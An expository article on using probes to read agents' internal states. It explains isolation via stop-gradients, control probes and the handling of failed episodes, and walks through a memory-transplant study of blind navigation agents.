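# Probing an agent's internal state: isolating the probe, controlling for false findings, and handling failed episodes

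## What a probe is, and three rules for using one

A probe is a small network that researchers train to predict some property from the internal state of another network. The internal state is the set of numbers the other network computes while doing its usual task, such as labelling photographs or finding a way through a building. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new cases, those numbers carry information about the property.

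The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached simple classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers. Language researchers had begun training similar classifiers on word representations in 2015, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). Most of these early probes were used on networks that take one input and give one output. An agent is harder to study because each action it takes changes what it observes next.

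Suppose an agent in a maze passes a door and, a hundred steps later, is in a different corridor. A probe can help show whether the agent remembers where the door was, provided the researchers follow three rules: the probe sends nothing back to the agent, they report its score alongside the scores of control probes, and they state what they do with runs the agent fails to complete. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) applied all three, but each rule has its own theory and disputes.

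### Agents, episodes, rewards and gradients

An agent is a system that acts in an environment and gets observations back. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the exchange as a loop. At time t the agent has an internal state zₜ. Its policy π, the rule that turns states into actions, picks an action aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment sends back an observation oₜ₊₁, and the agent computes its next state from all of these:

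zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where SU stands for "state update". In a maze the actions might be a step forward or a turn, and the observation might be the view ahead. That view is often ambiguous. The same picture of a door could come from many places in the maze, and each place may call for a different action, so an agent that reacts only to the present view will go wrong. It needs some record of where it has been.

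An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. Afterwards the environment resets, and the agent's internal state usually resets too. A reward is a number that scores what the agent does. For example, a designer might give one point for reaching an exit and subtract a little for every step. Reinforcement learning methods train an agent to increase its total reward.

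Training changes the agent's weights, the adjustable numbers a neural network computes with. In ordinary training, a formula called the loss measures how bad the network's output is. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would grow if that weight increased slightly. The training program finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every calculation that contributed to it. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

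Rewards change the weights less directly. The training program usually has no differentiable formula for the maze, so it works with the probabilities of the agent's own actions. When an action leads to more reward than usual, the program adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. An outside system can therefore change an agent either through a gradient that reaches the weights or by contributing to the reward.

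### Where the internal state is

The internal state of a network is the set of numbers it computes and carries while it runs. In a recurrent network, this includes a fixed-length list of numbers, usually written h, that the network carries from each step to the next as its memory. Training determines what the entries in this list represent. People can seldom tell what they represent by looking at them, so researchers need a probe.

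A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate list of numbers for each token at each layer. Each layer adds to the list from the layer below, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers are called activations, and the running total is called the residual stream.

A language model acts as an agent when it exchanges text with an environment. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do simulated household chores. The model gets an instruction and a description of a room, writes an action, and receives a new description. This repeats until the model finishes the chore or runs out of steps, and then it receives a reward. The paper uses the activations at one layer for the last token as the model's internal state.

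In this setting, if the maze environment's output once included a sentence about a door on the left, that sentence is still in the transcript, and the model can draw on it at any time. A probe on the last token's activations therefore tests only whether the model has carried the fact forward to the point where it computes its next action.

### Building a probe

In one example, each maze has a single door in its north, east, south or west wall. The researchers run the trained agent through a few thousand of these mazes and save its internal state at a chosen moment in each, for example a hundred steps after it passed the door. They label every saved state with the wall the door was in, using the simulator's map and never the agent's behaviour, since otherwise the probe might learn to predict what the agent does next.

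Then they fit the probe. The simplest common design is the linear probe that Alain and Bengio used:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the saved state, W is a table of weights with one row for each wall, and b is a set of four constants. Each row of W produces a score for its wall, and softmax turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a state of 500 numbers, the probe has 2,004 adjustable values. Training changes these values until the probe gives a high probability to the right wall, and it leaves the agent's weights unchanged.

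A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A probe with more layers can compute more and often scores higher, but its score is harder to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that when a complex probe succeeds, the state may encode the property, or the probe may have computed it from other information. They advise researchers to use the simplest probe that will do.

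The final test should use mazes that are new to both the agent and the probe. If the agent trained for a long time in one maze, its weights may hold the layout, and a probe could then predict the correct wall from an internal state that only identifies the maze. If the probe was trained on that maze, it could have memorised the answer. In a maze new to both, information about the door must have come either from the episode or from regularities that hold across all the mazes.

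Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) take similar care with language-model agents in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They fit a linear probe to hidden states saved from agents' runs, and split the data by task so that no test task appears in the training data. If they had split it by run, attempts at the same task would have been in both the training and test data, and a probe could have scored well just by recognising the task.

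### Decodable, learned and used

The claim "the agent remembers where the door was" could mean at least three things, and a good probe score directly supports only the weakest.

The weakest claim is that the door's position is decodable, meaning that a given kind of probe can recover it from the internal state. Whether it is decodable therefore depends on the kind of probe. Murphy mentions that an agent could, in the simplest case, keep every past observation as its state. Someone could then work out the door's position by retracing the whole route, yet a linear probe might fail to find it. A low score therefore does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

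A stronger claim is that the agent learned to store the door's position. Being able to decode the position does not establish this on its own, because a recurrent network with random weights also mixes each observation into its memory, where traces of the door may survive for many steps. Researchers have to show that training made the position easier to recover. Even then, the agent may not have needed the position itself but something correlated with it, such as the direction of the corridor behind the door, and the probe will pick up either. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, warn against taking a successful probe as a guide to the information a model relies on.

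The strongest claim is that the agent uses the information, meaning that it would act differently without it. This is hard to show with a probe. Belinkov traces the difficulty to how probes are built: researchers train the probe after the original network, and the probe's score does not reflect what the original network goes on to do. An internal state can also contain what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which earlier processing produced and no later step uses.

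To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the internal state and measure what happens to the network's behaviour. In the simplest case the property has two values, say a door on the left or on the right, and a linear probe has found a direction w in the state that separates them. The researchers replace the state h with

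h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w. The probe now gives the same answer whatever the state was. Another probe might still find the property along some other direction, so in practice researchers fit and subtract repeatedly. Then they let the agent continue from the altered state. If it can no longer find its way back to the door, that is evidence that it was using the information.

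The subtraction may damage other information that lies along w, so a change in the agent's behavior may have another cause. If the behavior doesn't change, the agent may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A related test, activation patching, replaces the information instead of deleting it. The researchers take the component along w from a run where the door was on the left, insert it into a run where the door was on the right, and see whether the agent turns left.

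### The three rules

The rules protect claims that information is decodable or learned. They cannot establish use, which takes an intervention of the kind just described.

The rule of isolation is that the probe sends no gradient and no reward to the agent. When researchers save the states of a finished agent to disk and fit the probe later, no gradient can travel back, and they satisfy the rule without trying. The danger comes when both networks train at the same time. The probe's loss L then depends on the agent's weights θ through the state h, and the chain rule gives

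∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂h)(∂h/∂θ)

By default, the training program would apply this gradient to the agent and reshape its memory until the door became easy to read from it. A stop-gradient prevents this. It returns its input unchanged but makes the program treat that input as a constant when computing gradients, according to the documentation of JAX, a machine learning library. The term ∂h/∂θ becomes zero, so the probe still learns from h but its loss has no effect on the agent.

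A stop-gradient blocks gradients from the probe, but it doesn't stop rewards from shaping the agent's memory. If the designers reward the agent whenever the probe predicts the right wall, training will favour whatever memory earns that reward. So the rule has to cover both gradients and rewards. Otherwise, researchers could wrongly conclude that the agent came to store the door's position by learning to run mazes, when the probe's gradients or rewards caused it to do so.

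The rule of controls is that a probe's score means little until researchers compare it with the score of a control probe. They train and test the control in the same way but replace the state or the labels, so that a genuine finding should disappear. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Suppose the maze probe names the right wall 80 percent of the time. Blind guessing among four walls would score 25 percent, but if the door is in the north wall in 60 percent of the mazes, a probe that ignores the agent and always answers "north" would score 60. If a probe on an untrained copy of the agent scores 75, the agent's training accounts for only five of the 80 points.

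To check the probe itself, the researchers replace the real labels by assigning walls at random, then measure how well the probe learns the random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues check their probes against both noise and shuffled labels. Controls like these prevent researchers from attributing a score to the agent's learning when the probe or the network's architecture alone would have reached it.

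The rule for failed episodes is that researchers report how they handle them, and handle them the same way for the real probe and its controls. Suppose the agent finishes 80 of 100 mazes, and the probe's prediction of the wall is correct in 76 of those 80 and in 8 of the 20 where the agent got lost. The probe's accuracy is 95 percent if researchers count only the finished runs and 84 percent if they count all of them. Both figures are correct, but the agent may have got lost in the other 20 mazes because it lost track of the door, so the 95 percent figure shouldn't be generalized beyond finished runs.

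Researchers sometimes have to leave out failed episodes. A probe that has to walk from the exit back to the door has no starting point if the agent never reached the exit, and an agent that never passed the door had nothing to store. Leaving out failures does more harm when researchers compare two agents. If one finishes half the mazes and the other finishes nearly all of them, the remaining sets of episodes will differ, probably with easier mazes over-represented in the weaker agent's set. Part of any gap between their probe scores will then come from the difference in mazes. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many episodes they dropped and by comparing the agents on the mazes that both completed.

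## Arguments from theory: why a probe must not change what it reads

Alain and Bengio included isolation in their definition of a probe. Their probes "do not affect the model training", and they named two ways to ensure this: put a stop-gradient between the network and the probe, or manage the probe's weights separately from the network's. In their diagrams, each probe connects to the network through the symbol for a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction.

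### Two training objectives

Call the agent's weights θ and the probe's weights φ. With an isolated probe, training solves two problems in order:

θ* = argmin L_agent(θ)

φ* = argmin L_probe(θ*, φ)

With a joined probe, it solves a single problem:

(θ*, φ*) = argmin [L_agent(θ) + λ L_probe(θ, φ)]

The number λ sets how much the probe's errors count. In the isolated version, φ does not appear in the first line, so the agent is the same as it would be without a probe. In the joined version, training shapes the agent partly to be readable, so if two settings of the weights do the task equally well, the objective favours the one that makes the property easier to predict.

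A probe whose gradients flow into the agent is an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that reinforcement learning researchers often deliberately train alongside the agent's main objective. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such tasks are used to improve an agent's internal state, especially when rewards are rare.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how far such tasks can reshape an agent. Their model agent keeps K features for each state of its environment and predicts future reward from weighted sums of them. They add many extra predictors with random, fixed weights and let the predictors' errors train the features. Even if the environment never pays any reward, the features change. As the number of predictors grows, the table of features Φ follows

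dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, γ is the discount on later rewards and I is the identity matrix. The features shrink, but the parts that lie along the leading eigenvectors of P shrink slowest, so in the end the features line up with the top K of them. In a maze, these are roughly the patterns that vary slowly from place to place, such as which end of the maze a location is in. An agent with nothing to gain from the layout thus comes to represent some of it. The theorem needs the predictors' weights to stay fixed. When Lyle and Rowland let them train too, the features developed differently.

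### A memory with two units

A much smaller example shows the mechanism. Suppose the environment produces two independent random numbers, a and b, each with mean zero and variance one. The agent's task is to report a. Its memory has two units:

h₁ = a and h₂ = v·b

The agent acts on h₁ alone, so the weight v has no effect on its performance. The probe tries to recover b by multiplying the second unit by a number c, and its average squared error is

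L = E[(b − cvb)²] = (1 − cv)²

Initially, v = 0 and c = 0.5, so the second unit is empty and the probe's error is 1, the same as if it always guessed zero. With the gradient blocked, v stays at zero because the agent's own loss does not depend on it, and no choice of c can reduce the probe's error.

Now let the gradient through, with a probe weight λ of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for v is

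∂L/∂v = −2c(1 − cv) = −1

so the first step moves v from 0 to 0.1. After ten steps on both numbers, v is about 0.84, c is about 0.95, and the probe accounts for 96 percent of the variance in b. The agent gives the same answers throughout, so nobody could detect the change by watching its behaviour.

This agent had a spare unit. An agent without one might have to give up some of its information about *a* to make room for *b*, which would hurt its performance. A paper on auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning, *Work in Progress* (2020), notes that such tasks have both helped and hindered agents.

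Suppose instead that the random starting weights happen to include v = 0.3. A probe refitted from scratch on this agent settles on c = 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and reads b perfectly, even though the gradient was blocked and the agent learned nothing about b. A stop-gradient doesn't guard against mistaking this result for learning, but a control probe on an untrained copy of the agent does, because that probe scores just as well.

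Controls cannot replace isolation, though. If v starts at zero and the probe's gradient can flow into the agent, the probe decodes b from the trained agent but not from the untrained copy. The comparison then makes it look as if the task created the memory, when the probe's gradient did.

Isolation also makes low scores informative. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) describes a linear decoder that predicted agents' positions in mazes from their memories, with its gradient blocked from reaching the agents. In an I-shaped maze, it was right 68.5 percent of the time for one agent and 87.8 percent for a plainer design. The paper suggests this is because the maze is symmetric, so a policy that treats both halves alike does not need the exact position. If the gradient had reached the agents, training would have pushed both to store their positions, and the difference might have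 disappeared.

### Rewards and quieter channels

Rewards get past a stop-gradient because they enter training as plain numbers. A basic update has the form

Δθ ∝ R · ∇ log π(a | h)

where π(a | h) is the probability of the chosen action a in state h, and R sets how strongly to reinforce that action. If part of R comes from the probe's output, the probe influences which actions the agent learns.

Suppose a maze agent gets a bonus of 0.5 whenever a probe correctly names the wall with the door. If the agent walks straight to the exit, the probe is right 25 percent of the time. If the agent first goes back to look at the door, the probe is right 90 percent of the time, but the detour lowers the task reward by 0.1. The average bonus rises from 0.125 to 0.45, which more than offsets the lost task reward, so training favours the detour. The probe can then decode the door's location because the bonus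 trained the agent to go and look. Some researchers reward probe scores on purpose, but the score is then a training target as well as a measurement. Wijmans and colleagues state that "no gradients (or rewards)" pass from their probe to the agent.

Other channels are easier to overlook.

A probe and an agent sometimes share early layers, for instance to process images. If the stop-gradient comes after those layers on the agent's side only, the probe still trains them. Placing the stop-gradient exactly where the probe reads the agent's state, and giving the probe its own layers from there on, prevents this. *SplitNet* (2019), a navigation system, uses a similar cut for the opposite purpose. It blocks the task's gradient at the visual layers to keep policy information from "leaking into the visual representation".

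**Gradient clipping.** Training programs often cap the overall size of a gradient. Suppose the cap is 1, the agent's gradient has size 3 and the probe's has size 4. If the program clips the agent's gradient alone, it reduces that gradient to 1. If it clips the two together, their combined size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it divides both by 5 and reduces the agent's gradient to 0.6. The probe has then shortened the agent's step by 40 percent without sending it any gradient. Clipping them together can't directly write b into the memory, but it produces a different agent. Researchers can avoid this by clipping the two networks separately.

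**Choosing checkpoints.** Using probe scores to choose which saved version of an agent to study can inflate the reported score. If the scores of 20 versions scatter randomly around 70 percent with a standard deviation of three points, the best will average about 76. The researcher should pick the version by its task performance and then fit the probe. Selecting by probe score is a milder problem than letting the probe's gradient update the agent, because selection cannot create a memory that task training didn't produce. The post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the related point that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment, meaning whether an AI system has the goals they intended.

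**Actions.** Some probes act on the environment. If a probe moves a chair or opens a door while the agent is still in the building, it changes the agent's later observations and memory. Wijmans and colleagues avoided this by starting the probe in a separate episode after the agent had finished. With a language model, the equivalent mistake would be to write the probe's output into the transcript the model continues to read.

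A probe fitted to saved states after training cannot affect that training, through its gradient or in any other way. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) fits its decoder this way, using 800 recorded episodes to predict an agent's next location from the agent's memory and chosen action. Using saved states can also be faster. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through a finished network, but could read saved states from disk at 6,000 per second. Fitting the probe after training still leaves the choice of checkpoint open.

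Researchers who need to probe during training can test for leaks by training the agent twice from the same random seed, once with the probe and once without, and comparing the weights. The two sets of weights should be identical if the hardware is deterministic and the probe has its own random number generator.

### The objection from information theory

Even a perfectly isolated probe faces a challenge over what its score means. Information theory measures how much a state R reveals about a property T by the mutual information

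I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

which is the uncertainty about T minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The data-processing inequality states that computation cannot increase this quantity. If a network computes its state from an input S, then I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Alain and Bengio noted that no layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, can contain more information about an image than the layer below, yet the error of their linear probes fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent near the output. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same picture printed as a page of computer codes. The codes contain at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

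Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this tension into an objection to probing. They studied the language model BERT and assumed that no two sentences give it the same internal state. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the state to the sentence, which gives

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

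and so the two quantities are equal. BERT's state contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and researchers know this before they train any probe. A perfect probe would reveal how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about language and not about BERT.

A probe's average loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the strongest probe they can train, which contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. They conceded that a network may make information easier to extract, and urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

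As a baseline, it proposes control functions. A control function c strips something out of the state, and the gain is the information lost:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For BERT, the control function replaced the vector for a word in context with one that depended only on the word. For the maze agent, it might replace the memory with the current view, so that the gain would measure what the memory adds to that view.

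Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText, a set of fixed word representations, in only five. The English gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61, and the Turkish estimate was −0.13. A true gain cannot be negative, so this estimate reflects the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12 percent of the total uncertainty.

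### Replies to the objection

The assumption behind the proof has held up well for language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models that read text from left to right, different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. In billions of tests on six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same state. The exceptions are contrived or come from choices such as rounding the numbers coarsely. In principle, then, a model's last-token state identifies its whole prompt, so an unlimited probe could always find a door mentioned a thousand words earlier, even if a linear probe could not. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly argues that text recovery has a single right answer and that the hard part is computing it efficiently.

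The assumption is less safe for an agent with a fixed-size memory. A memory with finitely many possible values cannot have a distinct state for every long history. In the two-unit example, an agent with v = 0 has lost b altogether. Wijmans and colleagues found that decoders recovered their agents' detours poorly, which is consistent with a loss of information, although a stronger decoder might have found more. When a network discards information, its state can contain less than its input, and a probe can help find out what it kept.

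Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the worry that a good score may reflect the probe's own learning. They split a probe's loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, the KL term, measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. Because KL is never negative, a low loss requires both a rich state and a probe that has learned the task well. They argued that it could come from either one. If two states both preserve the whole input, I(T; R) is the same for each, so any difference in their losses comes from the KL term, which depends on how close the probe got to the best possible predictions with its data and design.

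Zhu and Rudzicz also derived nearly identical error terms for control functions and for control tasks, which randomise the labels instead of the state. Their experiments support the similarity only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, rank correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. These are about as high as the correlations between accuracy and loss versions of a single method, but too low to show that the two methods would select the same probes.

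The most influential reply replaces mutual information with a measure that depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where each H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach, first without R and then with it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited family, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same mutual information about an enemy's plans, but decryption makes the plans readable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend this approach to training data. They point out that classical theory struggles to explain what AlphaZero, a game-playing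 system trained without human examples, learned from a few simple rules.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied usable information to probes and replied to Pimentel and colleagues that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." They also improved on the practice of subtracting a baseline's score. Suppose a maze agent's memory records the door only when the current view does not show it. A probe on the memory alone might score worse than one on the view, so subtracting the scores would miss that the memory contains exactly what the view lacks. Conditional probing instead gives one probe both the view and the memory, gives the other only the view, and reports the difference in their scores. Using this method on the language model RoBERTa, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information absent from the input layer persisted into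 deeper layers than the older comparison had suggested.

Pimentel himself revised the original framework a year later. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures how much information a learner can extract after training on a given number of labelled examples. This amount starts at zero and can fall below it. With few English examples of grammatical relations, BERT's long vectors made predictions worse because the probe overfitted, while fastText's vectors helped. On this view, ease of extraction depends on the amount of training data, so two probe scores are comparable only if the probes were trained on the same number of examples.

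Usable information also lets us describe precisely the damage from an open gradient. In the two-unit memory, the state determines b completely whenever v is not zero, so mutual information is the same at v = 0.3 and v = 1. But if the probe's multiplier c may not exceed 1, its lowest possible error is 0.49 at v = 0.3 and zero at v = 1. An open gradient would push v upwards and make b easier to read without adding any information about it. This would change the usable information, which is what the probe is meant to measure.

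## A complete experiment: reading the memory of blind navigation agents

Many navigation agents do well in unfamiliar buildings without a built-in component for making maps. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that such agents build maps in their general-purpose memory. To test this, they trained an agent with almost no senses, copied its memory into a second agent, and measured how much more directly the second agent travelled.

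### The agent and its task

The agent starts at a point S in a building and has to reach a target T. It knows T's position only relative to the start, for example five metres ahead and three to the right. It can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of T.

The agent has no camera or sense of touch. At every step it receives its own position and heading relative to the start, the position of T, its previous action, and its distance to T when that is less than half a metre. Without this last signal, the agents did not learn to stop reliably. The readings are exact, so the agent can always locate itself and T, but it gets no direct information about the walls between them. It can detect a wall only by trying to step forward and finding that its position has not changed as expected.

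Its memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. The LSTM has three layers, and each carries two lists of 512 numbers from step to step, 3,072 in all. Nothing in this design resembles a grid or a floor plan.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent in 483 scanned buildings for about two billion steps, with a standard reinforcement learning method. Stopping at T earned a reward of 2.5. Every other action earned

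r = (reduction in shortest-path distance to T) − 0.001

The simulator computes the shortest path from its own map, so the agent loses reward when it steps towards T into a dead end, even though the straight-line distance shrinks. The reward is never an input to the agent and is absent during testing, so it cannot reveal the layout of a test building. However, the paper concludes that maps emerge "solely through learning to navigate", and that learning used a reward that depended on the true floor plan at every step.

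The test used 18 buildings that the agent had never entered, with 56 episodes in each, or 1,008 in total. In each episode, the shortest route to T was between 1.2 and 30 metres long and at least 10 percent longer than a straight line. The agent reached T in 95.1 percent of the episodes, usually by following walls.

In a side experiment, the team trained each blind agent in a single building and gave it fixed coordinates for that building. These agents walked almost perfect shortest paths because training had stored the layout in their weights. Testing agents in new buildings avoids this problem.

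### Measuring the length of a route

Success alone does not distinguish a direct walk from a long search, so navigation researchers also report SPL, short for "success weighted by path length". For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · dᵢ / max(dᵢ, lᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded in episode i and 0 if it failed, dᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and lᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the agent walks 16, the episode scores 0.625. A failed episode scores zero however far the agent got. The maximum in the denominator keeps the score from going above 1, which could otherwise happen when an agent stops a few centimetres short of T.

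The paper's appendix prints "min" in place of "max" in the SPL formula, which must be a misprint. An agent's path is nearly always at least as long as the shortest one, so with a minimum the fraction would be 1 for almost every success, and SPL would roughly equal the success rate. The agent's SPL was 62.9 percent, far below its success rate of 95.1 percent. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average score of about 66 percent for the episodes it completed. A path with that score is roughly one and a half times as long as the shortest one.

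### The memory transplant

This inefficiency makes the main experiment possible. If the agent wanders on its way to T but its memory holds a map by the end, a second agent given that memory should be able to take a more direct route.

The agent first walks from S to T. The researchers then create a probe, a second agent with the same sensors, actions and network design, and copy the first agent's final memory into it:

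(h₀, c₀) of the probe = (h_T, c_T) of the agent

Here h and c are the two kinds of list in the LSTM, the subscript 0 marks the start of the probe's episode, and T marks the end of the agent's. The researchers start the probe at S and give it T as its goal. In a second version, they start it at T and give it S as its goal. In both versions the probe starts with the heading the agent had on arrival. It has its own position sensor and uses the same coordinates as the agent.

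The probe is much more complex than the linear classifiers used in most probing studies. It has millions of weights and is trained by reinforcement learning in the same buildings as the agent. The experiment measures the length of the probe's path, so the probe succeeds only if the memory contains information that helps it navigate. Researchers don't have to decide in advance whether that information takes the form of a grid, a list of turns or something else.

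Isolating the probe takes some care in this design because its starting memory is the output of the agent's network, and a gradient could flow back into that network through the copied memory. Wijmans and colleagues let neither gradients nor rewards pass from the probe to the agent, and wrote that from the agent's perspective "the probe does not exist." The agent only supplies the probe's data, which consists of starting points, targets and memories.

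When the agent failed to reach T, the probe's task was undefined, so the researchers created no probe. This removed 50 of the 1,008 test episodes.

The researchers compared the transplanted memory with two controls. The first probe started with a memory of zeros, which contains no information and is also how the agent itself started. The second started with the memory of an untrained agent. An untrained agent would never reach T on its own, so the researchers moved it along the trained agent's path. It received the same sequence of positions and actions as the trained agent, and only the weights that turned this experience into memory were different.

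### Results, and what to compare them with

The probe given the trained agent's memory reached an SPL of 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the agent itself. It beat both controls by about 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success. The untrained agent's memory helped the probe no more than zeros did, so the researchers found no sign that the LSTM design by itself produces a useful record. The probe did as well on the return journey from T to S as on the outward one, within the margin of error. A memory that stored only the sequence of turns would have helped less in reverse, and on the outward journey it would have reproduced the agent's detours.

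The paper's first comparison, 85.0 percent for the probe against 62.9 for the agent, overstates what the agent's memory contributed. The controls, one of which started with an empty memory, scored about 72 percent, about nine points above the agent. So about nine of the 22 points between agent and probe have some other cause, and the agent's memory accounts for the remaining 13.

The agent and the probe differ in more than the content of their starting memory, contrary to what Wijmans and colleagues write. The probe with the zeros started with a memory as empty as the agent's, yet their scores differ by nine points. Part of this gap comes from leaving out the episodes in which the agent failed and scored zero. The starting heading differs too. On the way back from T, the probe can make progress by turning around, because the agent has just arrived from that direction. On the outward journey,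 Wijmans and colleagues consider the heading uninformative about which way to set off. The probes also had their own training run. All three probes share these differences, so the comparison among them is unaffected.

Thirteen points is still a large effect. The controls fell about 28 points short of a perfect score and the probe with the real memory fell 15 short, so the real memory removed nearly half of the shortfall. The paper raises the objection in a footnote that a probe given a useless memory has a harder job than one given none, because it must learn to ignore that memory. If this handicap were serious, the probe given the untrained agent's memory would have done clearly worse than the one given zeros, and it did not.

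The paper also compares its probe with the best agents with cameras, which scored 84 percent on the same task, and concludes that a blind agent's memories are "as valuable as having vision". That conclusion is too strong, because the agents with cameras were entering each building for the first time, while the probe had the benefit of a completed trip and was tested only where that trip had succeeded.

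The results surprised Wijmans. He said in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* that his "first gut instinct" was that the team had made a mistake in the experimental design.

### Where the probe saves distance

The probe could be faster because it leaves out the agent's detours, or because it cuts through places where the agent never went. To separate these explanations, the researchers first marked by hand every excursion in 216 test episodes, meaning every stretch of the path that roughly forms a loop. They found at least one in 62 percent of the episodes. The average excursion was 101 steps and 8.23 metres long.

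They then compared the two paths point by point. Let D(agent, probe) be the average distance from a point on the agent's path to the nearest point on the probe's path, and D(probe, agent) the same in the other direction. Then

excursion removal = D(agent, probe) − D(probe, agent)

Suppose the agent's path has 100 points, 20 of them in a dead-end room about three metres from the probe's path, and the two paths otherwise coincide. The first distance is then about 0.6 metres. The second is zero, because every point on the probe's path is also on the agent's. The difference comes entirely from the agent's detour into the room.

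On the outward journey, this measure was 0.52 for the probe given the trained agent's memory, 0.23 for the probe given the untrained agent's memory, and 0.21 for the probe given zeros. The figures for the return journey were almost the same. Even a probe with no memory avoids some of the agent's detours, because nothing makes it repeat the agent's chance mistakes, but the trained agent's memory more than doubles the effect.

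The evidence for shortcuts through unvisited space is weaker. In episodes where the agent did worse than average, points on the probe's path were on average 0.32 metres from the agent's path on the way out and 0.55 metres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues compare these distances with zero, the value for a probe that stays exactly on the agent's path. The controls' distances would be a better comparison, because a probe with an empty memory would also score above zero if it happened to choose another corridor. The reported distances are also short, about one or two forward steps, which fits the paper's description of a probe that cuts across a room where the agent followed two of its walls.

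In another variant, the researchers switched off the probe's position sensor, so it had to navigate using only the transplanted memory and its last action. They also had to change the reward, because the probe otherwise struggled to learn to turn around. The probe often completed routes of up to about five metres, but did worse on longer ones.

### Drawing the map

A walking probe shows that the memory is useful for navigation. To test whether the memory contains a floor plan, the team trained a separate network to predict one from the agent's final memory.

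This decoder takes the 3,072 numbers and outputs a grid of 96 by 96 cells, each marked free or blocked. The researchers trained it on memories from 30 moments in each training episode and, as with the walking probe, let no gradient pass back to the agent. They asked for predictions only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited, and tested the decoder on 5,000 episodes in buildings new to both networks.

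They scored each drawing by the overlap between the predicted and the true map:

IoU = (cells in both) / (cells in either)

The average IoU (intersection over union) was 32.5 percent for the trained agent's memory and 12.5 percent for the untrained agent's. IoU is a strict measure. If the predicted and true areas are equally large, an IoU of 32.5 percent means that about 49 percent of the predicted cells are correct, and an IoU of 12.5 percent means that about 22 percent are. The trained agent's drawings are much better than the control's, but they are rough, and the appendix includes one that is badly wrong.

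Some of what the decoder draws cannot have come from the agent. When an agent follows a wall, the decoder tends to add a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor, though the agent never touched it. The decoder has learned from hundreds of buildings that walls often come in such pairs. Wijmans and colleagues accept this and describe the agent's memory as "necessary but not sufficient" for the map. The decoder for the untrained agent could learn the same pattern, so the 20-point difference measures what the trained memory adds to such general knowledge.

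### Collisions and forgotten detours

The simplest probe in the study is a linear classifier that predicts from the agent's memory, with 98 percent accuracy, whether its last action led to a collision. The researchers trained the probe on a million samples, then trained it again with a penalty on large weights and kept the fewest memory entries that preserved 99 percent of its performance. This identified individual entries that act as collision detectors.

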